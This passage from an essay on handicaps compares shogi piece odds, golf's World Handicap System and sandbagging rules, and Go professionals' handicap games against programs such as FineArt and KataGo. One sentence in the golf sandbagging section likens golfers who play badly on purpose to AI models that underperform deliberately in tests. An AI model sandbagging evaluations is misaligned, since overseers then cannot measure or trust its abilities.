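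The comparison assumes that a Japanese rank and a European grade are about equally wide. FESA treats them as equivalent when a player with a Japanese grade enters its list, adding one win and one loss against the midpoint of that grade to the player's first results, though later results can change the rating. If Japanese ranks were narrower, the official handicaps would be closer to adequate than these percentages suggest, but the ranks would have to be less than a third as wide as European grades for a lance handicap to fit a two-rank gap.

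The size of a rating point differs between systems. *PanAtlantik vs. PlayOk* (Toebbens, 2009) compared the joint European and American list with the ratings on PlayOK, a game server. Among 14 players with settled ratings on both, one PlayOK point corresponded to 1.75 points on the joint list. The 5 dan's bishop, which FESA values at 240 points, would be worth about 137 on PlayOK. Anyone who takes a handicap's value from a server's statistics has to convert it, and the conversion isn't constant, because the PlayOK scale seemed to stretch at higher ratings.

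### Uneven rungs

Go players can adjust a handicap by half a stone with komi, but shogi has no score to adjust, and the steps between its handicaps are large and irregular. By FESA's values, removing a rook instead of a bishop adds 0.6 grades, going from two pieces to four adds 1.4, and going from four to six adds 3.0. When a 1 dan gives the handicap, that last step is worth 240 Elo points. If two players would be even at a handicap halfway between four and six pieces, the weaker one will score about 33% with four and 67% with six, so no official handicap gives them a close match.

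Experts agree that the step from a four-piece to a six-piece handicap is large, but their estimates of its size differ. Nada Rensho, a 9 dan professional whom Kaufman regarded as the leading authority on big handicaps, thought six pieces was almost twice as large a handicap as four. FESA puts the ratio at 1.6. The official table counts the change as a single step, no bigger than the one before. Players can use a five-piece handicap in between, though its size depends on which knight is removed. Kaufman puts it at six ranks if the right knight is removed and seven if the left one is, because the weaker player's rook and bishop both point at the stronger player's left side.

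Giving pieces to the opponent instead of removing them allows more choices of handicap. Hidetchi (2017), in *New Handicaps*, reported on an experiment with this for the server 81Dojo. Giving the opponent a bishop was almost equal to removing two pieces, giving a rook to removing four, and giving a lance to removing a rook and a lance. On FESA's scale, giving away a bishop or a rook is therefore about 2.4 times as large a handicap as removing it. A factor of two would be natural, since one side loses the piece and the other gains it. The factor for the lance is 4.5, presumably because a lance in the corner does little early in the game, while the opponent can drop a lance in hand wherever it is useful.

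### Estimates from programs

Self-play could check the values from human play without relying on ranks. Yamashita (2021), in *将棋の駒落ちの強化学習* ("reinforcement learning of handicap shogi"), trained a program from scratch on even games and six handicaps at once, ranging from a lance to six pieces. Over 9.8 million self-play games, the system automatically weakened the side with the full set of pieces so that each side kept winning about half the time. The program learned to play like a strong dan player at every handicap, from either side.

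Yamashita kept the handicap fixed and varied the gap in strength, which finds the same even point as varying the handicap between fixed players. The amount of weakening that balances a rook, in Elo, would be the rook's rating value for this program. It wouldn't establish the rook's value for human players, because a deliberately weakened program makes different mistakes from a weaker person, and because a piece's value depends on the level of play. A reliable comparison would need many even and handicap games by the same players. Go servers have such games, but good data of this kind seem to be lacking for shogi.

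Programs have also given one another odds. In 2017, organizers devised two new handicaps for challengers to the champion program Ponanza. In one, the challenger started with its rook and bishop promoted to their stronger forms, which was evaluated as close to a rook handicap. The other let the challenger promote its rook on the first move and was evaluated as close to a bishop handicap. Evaluating two starting positions as equally favourable doesn't establish how many games a challenger would win from either.

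### Studying the handicap

Every standard handicap up to eight pieces has its own established *joseki*, or standard sequences of opening moves. Against an opponent who is missing four pieces, for example, teachers most often recommend the climbing silver. The weaker player advances a silver general to break through, and uses the rook and a loose pawn to distract the defenders. Kaufman doubts that it works as well as its reputation suggests.

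This theory exists because the missing pieces leave specific weaknesses. Without a rook and bishop, the stronger player has no long-range attack, and without lances, the edges of the board are weak. A plan that exploits these weaknesses may be useless in an even game. Two amateurs who score equally against each other in even games can therefore need different handicaps against the same professional if only one has studied the rook handicap. The value of such study in rating points is unknown. The stronger side can study too, and a professional who teaches regularly will know the usual plans and how to avoid them.

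Knowledge of one handicap doesn't carry over fully to the next. Removing a rook and removing a bishop create different weaknesses and call for different plans, so a student can play evenly at one handicap and be surprisingly weak at a smaller one. In that case, the weaker side's chances don't rise steadily with the handicap, and no single handicap marks the point where the two sides are even. Nakakura also writes that quite a few players dislike handicap games, so those who often play them are probably not typical of their rank.

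### Professionals and programs

Amateurs commonly measure their strength by whether they can beat a professional who plays without a rook. In *形造り*, Omoto (尾本) recalls that beating a senior professional at this handicap counts as amateur 4 or 5 dan strength. He beat Yoshinori Kimura, a professional 9 dan, after nearly ten attempts, and the Japan Shogi Association awarded him 5 dan. By the Elo formula, one win in ten would leave him about 380 points short of an even match at that handicap, though ten games are far too few to say so with any confidence. Because a single win is enough to earn the rank, the test also favours people who keep trying.

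There is even less evidence about programs. In *The Stockfish of shogi*, Kaufman describes his January 2020 games against Dolphin, a free program rated about a thousand Elo points above the best human. Even with three times as much thinking time as the program, he needed it to give up both rook and bishop for him to have decent chances. He had beaten several former world champions and near-champions when they gave up only a rook. Based on simulations, he thought Dolphin could give the Meijin a bishop and still come out ahead, at least in fast games, but he hadn't heard of anyone trying it.

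His two personal results point to a similar gap. In FESA's grades, two pieces minus a rook is 3.6 − 2.1 = 1.5, exactly the value of a bishop. This agreement is weak evidence, because "decent chances" and "have beaten" are both less precise than an even score, and his extra thinking time further handicapped the program.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with the rating, though. At the 5 dan's conversion rate, a bishop closes 240 of the thousand points, and even a six-piece handicap would leave the program slightly ahead. If the handicap that makes a game against the Meijin even were only a little above a bishop, a bishop would have to be worth three or four times as many points at that level as it is between strong European amateurs. The thousand-point lead, which presumably comes largely from games between programs, may also overstate how well the program would do against people. A match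 at bishop and rook odds would help distinguish between these explanations. Without one, the handicap a top professional would need against today's programs is an informed guess, and the handicap needed against perfect play is more speculative still, because there is no perfect player to test it against.

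## Golf: strokes subtracted from the score

Golfers count the strokes they need to get a ball into each of 18 holes, and the lowest total wins. A golf handicap is the number of strokes a player subtracts from this total after the round.

Golf is easier to handicap than Go or shogi because the opponents barely affect each other's play. Each golfer hits their own ball around the same course, and Yun (2011), in *History Of Handicapping, Part IV*, calls the game a "solitary endeavor". A golfer can therefore use one handicap, calculated from rounds against the course, with every opponent. Researchers can also easily test whether a handicap is fair by taking any two recorded rounds, subtracting strokes from one and seeing who would have won, even if the two golfers never met. Nobody can do this with Go records, because every move was a reply to a particular opponent.

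### From twenty scores to a number of strokes

The United States Golf Association (USGA) and the R&A, which governs golf in most other countries, introduced the World Handicap System in 2020. It first turns each score into a *score differential*, for which the USGA gives the formula

(113 / slope rating) × (adjusted score − course rating − conditions adjustment).

The course rating is roughly what a *scratch* golfer, one with a handicap of zero, scores there when playing well. The slope rating describes how much harder the course is for weaker golfers, and 113 is the standard value. The score is "adjusted" because no hole can count for more than two over par (the standard number of strokes for the hole) plus any handicap strokes the player gets there. The last term, which ranges from −1 to +3, corrects for unusual weather or course conditions based on how that day's scores compare with expectations.

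The player's *Handicap Index* is the average of the lowest 8 of the most recent 20 differentials, according to the R&A's *Handicap Index Calculation*, with a maximum of 54.0. To play on a particular course, the golfer converts the index into a course handicap, using the formula in the USGA's *Rules of Handicapping FAQs*:

index × (slope rating / 113) + (course rating − par).

The last step multiplies the course handicap by an allowance for the format. The R&A's *Appendix C* recommends these, among others:

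| Format | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Individual stroke play (lowest total wins), 30 to 100 players | 95% |
| Individual stroke play, fewer than 30 players | 100% may be suitable |
| Singles match play (most holes won) | 100% |
| Four-ball match play (each pair counts its better score on a hole) | 90% |
| Four-ball stroke play | 85% |
| Foursomes match play (partners share a ball) | 50% of the difference between the pairs' combined handicaps |

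Suppose Adam and Ben play only on a course with a par of 72, a course rating of 71.5 and a slope rating of 125. Adam's eight best adjusted scores are 78, 79, 79, 80, 80, 81, 81 and 82. Ben's are 92, 94, 95, 96, 96, 97, 98 and 100. In normal conditions, Adam's 78 gives a differential of (113/125) × (78 − 71.5), or 5.9.

| | Adam | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight best scores | 80 | 96 |
| Handicap Index | 7.7 | 22.1 |
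| Course handicap | 8.0 | 23.9 |
| Strokes received in singles match play | 0 | 16 |
| Strokes received in stroke play at 95% | 8 | 23 |

In match play, the lower handicap counts as zero and the other player gets the difference in strokes. Ben subtracts one stroke on each of the 16 holes that rank highest on the club's list for allocating strokes. Sixteen is also the difference between the two players' averages, 96 and 80, because the slope and course ratings cancel out when both players play all their rounds on the same course.

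If Adam and Ben play another course with the same par and course rating but a slope rating of 145, Ben gets 19 strokes. With a slope rating of 100, he gets 13.

### Why the gap widens on harder courses

American courses used to have only one rating, based on the scratch golfer. Yun describes two courses of about 6,500 yards. A scratch golfer should score 70 on the open one and about 74 on the other, which has narrow fairways and many hazards. The difference is much larger for an average golfer, so a player with a handicap of 12 from the difficult course was much better than a player with a 12 from the easy one.

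In 1979 the USGA set up a research team to study the problem. Dean Knuth, a team member who later became the USGA's director of handicapping, describes the work in *A two parameter golf course rating system*. When average golfers changed courses, their scores changed by about three strokes more than the course ratings predicted, and by 12 in extreme cases. Plotted against the players' handicaps, scores on a course lie near a line that is steeper on harder courses. On an average course, the score rises by 1.13 strokes for each stroke of handicap, and the standard slope rating of 113 is this number without the decimal point.

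To rate a course, trained raters estimate two points on the line instead of plotting actual scores. One point is for a scratch golfer and the other is for a "bogey" golfer, whose index is about 20 for men and 24 for women. The slope rating is the difference between the two estimated scores multiplied by 5.381 for men or 4.24 for women, so a difference of 21 strokes for men gives a slope rating of 113.

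The estimates start from the length of the course. For men, the scratch rating is the yardage divided by 220, plus 40.9, and the bogey rating is the yardage divided by 160, plus 50.7. At 6,500 yards, these are 70.4 and 91.3. The raters then grade ten obstacles, such as trees, bunkers and water, from 0 to 10 on every hole. Under Knuth's formulas, one more point for every obstacle on every hole adds 2.0 strokes to the scratch golfer's expected score and 4.7 to the bogey golfer's, so the gap between them grows by 2.7 strokes and the slope rating rises by about 15.

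Knuth reports a goodness of fit of 0.989 for scratch golfers and 0.957 for bogey golfers. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because many holes in the championship data were too similar for the fitting to work and the researchers selected 74 dissimilar ones. The USGA tested the system on six extreme courses in California in 1981 and throughout Colorado in 1983. Knuth says the error from changing courses has since fallen to the level of sampling noise, but gives no figures.

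A slope rating describes only how the gap between players changes, so a course can be hard for everyone and still have an ordinary slope rating. A USGA official quoted by the USGA (2025) calls the idea that slope ratings measure absolute difficulty "probably the No. 1 misconception".

One number also can't fit every golfer of the same standard. Knuth found that 80% of bogey golfers matched the model to within one stroke. Another 12% were "Steady Eddies", who hit the ball short and straight and lose more strokes than expected on long courses. The other 8% were "Wild Willies", who hit it far and inaccurately and struggle on tight courses. So a Steady Eddy and a Wild Willy with the same index are unequal on most courses, and which of them is better depends on the course. Playing indoors changes the game even more than switching courses. The R&A and USGA plan to introduce handicaps for simulator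 golf in 2028, but Devaney (2026), in *Simulator Golf Is Getting Its Own Handicap System*, reports that these won't transfer to the golf course.

### The edge left to the better player

Before 2020, the USGA averaged the best 10 of a golfer's last 20 differentials and multiplied the result by 0.96. A golfer whose ten best differentials averaged 15.48 got an index of 14.8. The 4% reduction takes more strokes from weaker golfers because their handicaps are larger. The USGA called it the "bonus for excellence" and described it as a small percentage below perfect equity, meant to give players a reason to improve.

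Knuth (2008) explained in *Golf Digest* that the USGA also considered that high-handicap golfers are harder to predict and have more room to improve. By Knuth's figures, the better player should win 53% of matches when the handicaps differ by one stroke and 60% when they differ by six. The old American handicap was thus deliberately smaller than the one needed to equalize outcomes.

Dividing by 0.96 wouldn't have removed the whole edge, however, because the index measures a golfer's good rounds and not the average one. Yun puts the share of rounds in which an average golfer plays to their handicap at only about 25%. If a golfer's differentials follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best 8 of 20 average about μ − 0.93σ. The difference between Ben's index and Adam's is then

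(μ_Ben − μ_Adam) − 0.93(σ_Ben − σ_Adam).

The first part is the gap between their average rounds. The second part reduces Ben's handicap if his scores vary more than Adam's, as weaker golfers' scores usually do. Ben's very good rounds lower his index, but he rarely plays that well when he meets Adam.

In *Equitable Handicapping in Golf*, the statisticians Derek Bingham and Tim Swartz used the 1997 records of 49 men at a club in British Columbia to measure how much the spread changes with skill. The standard deviation of the differentials was about 2.74 + 0.053 × index, which gives 3.1 for Adam and 3.9 for Ben. On their home course, Adam would then average about 83 and Ben about 100. The gap is nearly 17 strokes, and Ben receives 16.

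Being 0.8 strokes short matters little in one round, because the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 5.5 strokes. Adam would win about 56% of the time. Under the old formula he would have won about 59%, with half of his edge coming from the 4% reduction and half from the use of good rounds. The USGA's *WHS Change Summaries 2020* says the 4% reduction was dropped because it was hard to explain and because counting 8 scores instead of 10 made it unnecessary. If this model is roughly right, the reform removed the edge from the 4% reduction but slightly increased the edge from unequal spread.

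### Tests with recorded rounds

Studies of the older handicap system agree that it favored the better of two players, but differ on how much. According to Bingham and Swartz, Francis Scheid simulated matches in 1977 using 1,000 scores from a club in Massachusetts. When the handicaps differed by more than three strokes, the better golfer won over 60% of the time, and in some cases 85%. Lawrence Kupper and colleagues at the University of North Carolina combined statistical theory with the scores of almost 200 players and put the better golfer's chance of winning at 60% to 70%, according to Scientific American's *Held Back by a Golf Handicap?*. Kupper blamed this advantage on the use of only the best 10 of 20 scores, according to The Irish Times' *Dr Kupper's lonely golf club band gets rough edge of the tee*.

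The better player's edge was smaller in a later study of match play, *Improving fairness in match play golf through enhanced handicap allocation*. Chan, Madras and Puterman simulated more than 70,000 matches by drawing repeatedly from 392 recorded rounds, and the better player won 53% of the matches.

In match play, the placement of handicap strokes matters as well as their number. A stroke is wasted on a hole that the weaker player would have won anyway or would have lost by two or more. Chan and colleagues therefore tried giving both players their full handicaps instead of giving only the weaker player the difference. Adam would subtract one stroke on each of the 8 top-ranked holes. Ben would subtract one on all 18 holes and a second on the top 6. Ben's net advantage is still 16 strokes, but two of them move from the holes ranked 7th and 8th to those ranked 17th and 18th. In a summary for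 golf.com, Chan and Puterman report that this change, together with an extra half stroke as a tiebreaker on one hole, made the matches fair.

### Two players or a hundred

Bingham and Swartz instead asked who wins when both golfers are playing well. They used each man's first 20 rounds of the season to set his handicap and the next 20 to test it, which gave 980 test scores. They then paired each golfer's two best net scores (scores minus the handicap) with everybody else's. In these 4,684 simulated matches, the better golfer won 34.3%, lost 52.8% and tied the rest.

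This result is consistent with Kupper's. The weaker golfer's scores vary more, so he has more terrible rounds and more brilliant ones. Against a single opponent, a terrible round loses the match, and a brilliant one often wins it by more than necessary. In a large field, only the brilliant rounds matter, because mediocre rounds don't win prizes either. Ben is more likely than Adam to lose a match between them, but he is about twice as likely to beat his handicap by five strokes or more (1.9% of rounds against 0.9%).

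We can use the same normal model to calculate the size of the reversal in a hypothetical competition with 50 players like Adam and 50 like Ben, all playing independently.

| Handicap strokes | Adam beats Ben head to head | One of the 50 Bens wins the field |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 66% |
| 95% | 61% | 54% |

Taking away 5% of everyone's strokes brings the large field close to even but makes the two-player contest less fair, and no percentage equalizes both. The equalizing handicap therefore depends on what counts as winning, even for the same golfers on the same course.

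The official allowances deal with this by using different targets. The R&A wants singles matches to give each side the same chance of winning, but it chose the 95% allowance for medium-sized fields so that all players have a similar chance of finishing in the top 10% when they play well. It suggests 90% if many entrants have high handicaps. Team formats need a cut for the same reason as large fields, because a pair that counts only its better score on each hole can ignore one partner's bad holes. *A Study of Fairness in Fourball Golf Competition*, which simulated games from historical player data, found that golfers with high handicaps had an advantage in four-ball match play because their scores had high variance.

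Bingham and Swartz proposed a more thorough remedy, measuring a round by how many standard deviations it lies from the golfer's own average. Every golfer's results would then have the same distribution, and contests of any size would be fair. When they used each golfer's four best rounds, the better player won 50.3% of the simulated matches scored this way. That is encouraging, but they estimated the spread from the same 980 rounds they used to test the method. The formula also bases the spread on the player's index, so it would penalize a weak but consistent golfer, such as an older player who hits the ball short and straight.

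Data since the reform come mostly from Britain and Ireland, which adopted the World Handicap System in late 2020. In Stableford competitions, golfers earn points on each hole for their net score against par. Women & Golf describes a study of nearly two seasons by the golf service HowDidiDo, in which the average scores of the handicap categories differed by just under two points, down from more than 12 before the change. But even when averages are equal, more variable players have a better chance of winning a competition with many entrants.

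Club golfers with low handicaps often complain that players with high handicaps win everything. According to National Club Golfer's *High-handicap golfers are dominating club competitions*, England Golf replies that there are more high-handicap players. The average handicap index in England is 17.1 for men and 27.2 for women. To test whether one group wins too often, one has to compare its share of the prizes with its share of the entries, not just count its wins.

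### Sandbagging

Because a golfer's handicap is based on their past scores, they have a reason to play badly on purpose when little is at stake, so that they get more strokes when the result matters. Golfers call this sandbagging. AI models that underperform on purpose in tests raise a similar problem.

Using only the best 8 of 20 rounds gives some protection against sandbagging. A golfer can deliberately play several bad rounds without much effect, because the calculation drops the 12 worst scores. To raise the index substantially, a sandbagger has to keep nearly all good rounds out of the record.

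The World Handicap System also limits how fast an index can rise, but not how fast it can fall. It compares each new value with the player's lowest index over the past year and halves any increase beyond 3.0 strokes. If a golfer's low was 10.0 and the latest calculation gives 13.4, the index becomes 13.2. A hard cap stops the total rise at 5.0 strokes, which this golfer would reach with a calculated value of 17.0.

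If Ben inflated his index by the five strokes the caps still allow and then played normally, his chance of beating Adam would rise from 44% to about 80%. The caps also restrict golfers whose play has really declined, though a club committee can override them in cases of injury or illness. They take effect only once a player has 20 scores on record, but a newcomer can get an index after three.

Another rule adjusts for suspiciously good rounds. A differential between 7.0 and 9.9 strokes below the player's index lowers all of the last 20 differentials by one stroke, and a differential 10.0 or more below lowers them by two. Under the normal model, Ben would trigger this rule about once in 300 rounds with an honest index and about once in 13 with an index five strokes too high. The rule therefore separates the two cases fairly well, but a round in the 7.0 to 9.9 range removes only one of the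 five extra strokes, and the reduction fades as new scores replace the old ones. A sandbagger who knows the rule can also ease off near the end of a good round and win by less.

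## Go professionals against superhuman programs

The closest equivalent in Go to a golf course, which is the same standard for everyone, would be a perfect player, who never makes a move that worsens the result they can force. Professionals used to guess how many handicap stones they would need against such a player, whom they called God. Two members of a Go forum recalled these guesses in *Code Name* (xela, 2026). One thought it was Go Seigen who called the outcome uncertain with two stones, was quite sure of winning with three and would have bet his life on the game with four. The other remembered professionals who claimed they would always win with three stones, or perhaps four.

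Go Seigen's saying, taken literally, means that the equalizing handicap against perfect play is about two stones. Nobody could check this even roughly until programs overtook the professionals. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, without a handicap in either match. These results show that a gap exists but not how large it is, so players began to measure it in stones.

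### FineArt's two-stone games

In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent had its program FineArt play handicap games on Fox, an online Go server. A reply in *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps against 9d players* (event_horizon, 2017) gives the records of two FineArt accounts as 68–22 and 19–12. These totals combine games at handicaps of two to four stones, so we can't use them to find the handicap at which each side would win half the games. We also can't learn much about professionals from them because, according to event_horizon, only a few of the two- and three-stone games were against professionals, most of whom were inactive or low-rated.

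In January 2018, an upgraded FineArt gave professionals two stones in 34 games and won 30, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*. Ke Jie lost his game in 77 moves and admitted afterwards that FineArt was as strong as he was even when it gave him two stones.

FineArt won 30 of 34 games, or 88%, which puts it 350 Elo points ahead after the handicap (95% interval roughly 170 to 590). If a stone is worth about 300 Elo points between professionals, closing that gap would take another 1.2 stones. The equalizing handicap would then be a little over three stones, though anything from two and a half to four would fit the results.

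By one account, FineArt kept up this win rate. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz in 2026 that it wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals, slightly less against the very best and more against average ones. Morse said the games were casual, with about a minute per move for each side. The professionals had no serious prize money to play for, so the games may overstate the handicap they would need when trying their hardest.

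### BlueSpot

The organizers of an event called Code Name: BlueSpot tried to find the even point directly. On 14 April 2026 they had professionals play an AI program, changed the handicap after each game and offered the professionals cash incentives. The forum contributor xela pieced together this tally from the game records:

| Stones | Games | Won by the human |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
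| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

If this was a staircase with steps of one stone, the games must have been played at five, six, five, six, five, four and three stones, in that order, because no other order fits the tally. The handicap averaged 4.9 stones over the seven games, but the human side won the fourth, fifth and sixth, so the handicap was still falling when the games ended.

This would put the even point at around four or five stones, more than FineArt's results suggest. The time limits probably account for part of the difference. Each game had five minutes of main time, followed by three 30-second periods, which gives a professional very little time to check a complicated fight. The only three-stone game ended when the human ran out of time, so it doesn't show who would have won on the board.

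The games are also poorly documented. Xela did not get the players' names, found little information on the event's website, and introduced the tally with "seems to be". If several professionals of different strengths took part, the seven games don't form a single staircase, and the average has no clear meaning.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

The match between Shin Jinseo and KataGo in July 2026 was much better documented. Shin had been the world's top-ranked player for years, and KataGo is widely considered the strongest Go program available. A Korean math workbook publisher and the Korea Economic Daily staged the match for the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's games against AlphaGo. Shin received two stones in recognition of the program's superiority (정, 2026, *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*). The handicap was thus based on judgment rather than on earlier trials between the two.

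White received half a point of komi, mainly to prevent draws. Morse valued Shin's advantage at 18 or 18.5 points, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put it at about 17. The formula for handicap stones gives 19 points if each free move is worth 13.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result for Shin | Part of an 18.5-point lead used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Lost by resignation | All of it |
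| 2 | 19 July | 290 or 299 | Won by 4.5 points | 14 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Won by 11.5 points | 7 points |

The first game went badly from the opening. On move 3, KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance. According to Morse, Shin took this as a sign that the program would play moves meant to exploit him rather than the best moves. He became too defensive, then tried to make up for it by invading the centre and starting a fight. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that he resigned after 245 moves.

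Shin spent more than a month preparing a strategy for the second game. He chose the "flying knife", a long and complicated standard sequence that fills much of a corner, so that KataGo would have less of the board left to catch up on. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin said later that he had thought for a while that he was losing. He won after about 4 hours and 50 minutes. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls this the first win by any professional against KataGo in an official game.

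The third game had no big fight. Shin held his territory, attacked on move 80 and turned the stones he gained along the top and in the centre into points. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reported that he won by 11.5 points. The prize was 250 million won, including his playing fee, and a luxury car.

### More than two stones

Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Go programs can *ponder*, or keep searching while the opponent thinks, but the organizers stopped KataGo's search during Shin's turns. If KataGo used its full 20 seconds on each of its roughly 145 moves in the second game, it searched for about 48 minutes. Shin would then have used the remaining four hours or so, about five times as long.

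KataGo also ran on modest hardware for a match of this kind. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a brief the site labels as machine-generated, lists four RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card from 2020. Morse mentioned that people who ran KataGo at home with longer searches found different moves in some of the second game's fighting. More search would therefore have changed KataGo's play, but nobody has shown that it would have changed the result.

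"Two stones" doesn't fully describe the equalizing handicap, because Shin started with a two-stone advantage and KataGo's time and search were also limited. If the organizers had let KataGo ponder, Shin might have needed more stones for the same results. Nobody measured how many stones the time limit was worth, so one can't adjust for it to find the gap under equal conditions.

A handicap stone doesn't have a fixed value in Elo. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin started the third game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. KataGo's ordinary estimates assume that two equally strong players finish the game, so a 99% chance means that the handicap is worth about 800 Elo points at KataGo's level. The same handicap, which amounts to one and a half free moves, would be worth only about 450 points at the 300 points per stone estimated from professional records.

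If this handicap did make Shin and KataGo even, the gap between them could be 450 or 800 Elo points, depending on the conversion from handicap to Elo. The higher figure comes from a program's prediction rather than from game results, but it differs from the lower one in the direction expected from human games, where each stone is worth more Elo points between stronger players.

### KataGo's handicap mode

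KataGo has a special mode for handicap games, and whether it was on affects the measurement. A program that always assumes an equally strong opponent plays poorly when giving stones, because it starts far behind and the moves that lose least against perfect replies often make the game easy for a weaker player.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, described the remedy in *KataGo new run*, a forum post he wrote as lightvector. KataGo learns by playing against itself. In a small share of these games, one side gets more playouts, and the other gets handicap stones or extra points to compensate. An additional input to the neural network indicates which side has more playouts. The network learns that complicated, aggressive play works well for that side and that solid play works well for the other. Because both sides keep adapting, the weaker side soon learns to avoid any trick that works too well.

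In a handicap game, KataGo searches as usual, but its network receives the input for the stronger side on its own moves and the input for the weaker side on the opponent's. Wu noticed that in high-handicap games the new version no longer began by invading all four corners at the same standard point, although it still tended to play this invasion in even games.

The setting for this is the *playout doubling advantage*. KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, allows fixed values from −3 to 3. Each unit is a doubling, so at 3 KataGo plays as if it had eight times as many playouts as its opponent, and at −3 as if it had an eighth as many. By default, KataGo sets the value from the handicap and komi. This is controlled by a parameter of 0.045 which, judging by its name, appears to limit the value to 0.045 doublings for each point of the opponent's lead.

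On that reading, Shin's lead of 18.5 points would allow at most 0.83 doublings, so KataGo would play as if it had up to 1.8 times as many playouts as Shin. The maximum of three doublings would require a lead of 67 points, which is worth between five and six handicap stones. The setting thus implies an exchange rate of about 22 points per doubling. But its purpose is to produce a suitable style of play, and Wu gives no win rates to show that a doubling offsets a 22-point lead.

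The mode is on by default, and according to the settings file it "greatly improves handicap strength", but it was apparently off in this match. Morse first took the strange move in the first game as a sign that the mode was on, but later told Lantz that KataGo had played without it, which made the move extremely unlikely and hard to explain. Morse spoke with Wu during the match, so this account is probably right, though secondhand.

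It is unclear how much the mode would have helped. Morse thought it would have made the fight in the second game harder for Shin and could have won the game for KataGo. But the weaker side in KataGo's training uses the same network as the stronger side and only searches less, so it judges positions equally well but reads ahead less. Shin, in Morse's assessment, read ahead better than KataGo in all three games but was much worse at judging which of several outcomes was best. A style designed to exploit shallow reading may therefore be less effective against him.

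### How Shin spent his lead

A player with an 18-point lead doesn't need the best move. A solid move that loses a point or two but prevents a fight can be worthwhile, because a lost fight may lose the player 20 points at once. Morse described much of Shin's loss of points in the third game as deliberate, with Shin letting the lead shrink to simplify the rest of the game.

Shin also had to allow for points he would lose unintentionally. Professionals usually fall behind a program through many small inaccuracies, perhaps a fifth of a point each, rather than obvious mistakes. In the third game, Shin gave up a net 7 points over about 110 moves, or 0.06 points per move. At the second game's rate of about 0.1 points per move, the lead would have lasted for about 190 of his moves, and he needed it to last for only about 145.

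This explains why the flying knife was a good choice. Shin had memorized the correct moves, so he could play much of the corner without losing points, which left fewer moves on which he could lose them. KataGo's search treats such a sequence as hard for both sides, even when the opponent has studied the answers. Study mattered in handicap shogi for the same reason.

The lead also made up for Shin's weaker judgment. In Morse's example, Shin can see that one line of play leaves him ahead by 7 points and another by 9, but he can't tell which is which. A series of such wrong choices would lose an even game, but with two stones he can make several and still win. Stones help less when the danger is one large fight, as in the first game.

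The handicap affects how both sides play, so the final scores are not a more precise measurement than wins and losses. Shin used up only 7 points of his handicap in the third game, less than the usual komi of 7.5, so on paper he would have won with no handicap beyond moving first and giving no komi. Morse pointed this out but added that he didn't believe it. Without a lead, Shin could not have relied on safe play, and KataGo would have had no deficit to make up. His 11.5-point winning margin therefore doesn't show that the handicap was 11.5 points too large.

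### The surprise and its explanations

Before the match, most people in the Go world expected Shin to lose, and according to 观察者网's summary of Korean reports, they would have counted a single win as a success. KataGo had already beaten professionals overwhelmingly at two stones. Shin had aimed for three wins, but 羊城晚报 reports that after the first game he thought winning even one game would be hard.

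The result is surprising if FineArt's record is the baseline, because a player with a 10% chance of winning each game wins at least two of three only 2.8% of the time. A 25% chance per game, still well below even, would make the result unremarkable, since Shin would then win the match about 16% of the time. The difference between 10% and 25% is about 190 Elo points, or roughly two thirds of a stone by the professional exchange rate.

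Several differences from the earlier games favored Shin and could account for those 190 points. Morse considers Shin the strongest human player in history by a wide margin, so an average professional's results probably understate Shin's chances. Shin also had a month to prepare, a large prize to play for, and hours of thinking time, while the professionals on Fox had about a minute per move. KataGo couldn't compute during Shin's turns and was apparently not using its handicap mode. Three games are too few to separate the effects of these differences from each other or from luck.

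Morse was clear that KataGo's trouble with encircled groups of stones played no part in Shin's wins. Researchers had earlier found that amateurs could beat the program by exploiting this weakness.

The organizers may end up separating some of the causes. They hope to hold the match every year, and Morse expected that Shin would get two stones again next time, but that KataGo would ponder and use its handicap mode. If Shin won again, they might reduce the handicap and turn the two features back off. This would be a staircase that varies both the stones and the program settings. Changing one at a time would be more informative, but at three games a year even a single comparison would take a very long time.

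### The distance to perfect play

KataGo is not perfect either, so Shin's distance from perfect play is the distance from Shin to KataGo plus the distance from KataGo to perfect play. Morse is fairly confident that KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of a perfect player, and suspects that the distance is no more than komi. The main argument is that the best programs can barely beat each other. When KataGo plays itself, its errors are often around a tenth of a point. Morse once mistook a move for an oversight when it was part of a plan to complicate a game KataGo was losing by a point.

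Close games between programs are weak evidence, however. Programs that learn by similar methods may share errors, which neither side would then exploit. This is why the weakness with encircled groups went unnoticed despite huge numbers of self-play games. Husna and Müller (2024) avoid the problem by comparing KataGo with an exact solver, which finds the optimal moves and scores. This works only for endgame puzzles that divide into independent parts, so it can't provide a figure for the whole game.

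If Morse's 14 points is right and Shin and KataGo are even at 18.5 points, Shin would need 32.5 points against a perfect player, which is the value of three stones at 13 points per free move. That is one stone more than the even point in Go Seigen's saying and within the range professionals used to guess. But if Shin's true even point against KataGo is nearer to three stones, as FineArt's results suggest it is for other professionals, the total is closer to four stones.

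The sum also doesn't specify how the perfect player would choose its moves. With two stones on the board, White loses against correct play, so a player who knows only which moves win and which lose would see no difference between its moves and might play any of them. A player who minimizes the losing margin would do better, and this is roughly what Morse meant by a perfect player without knowledge of KataGo's weaknesses. A third player could know exactly which positions Shin misjudges and steer towards them. All three play perfectly in even games, but Shin would need more stones against the third than against the first.

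## Chess masters against engines that start without a piece

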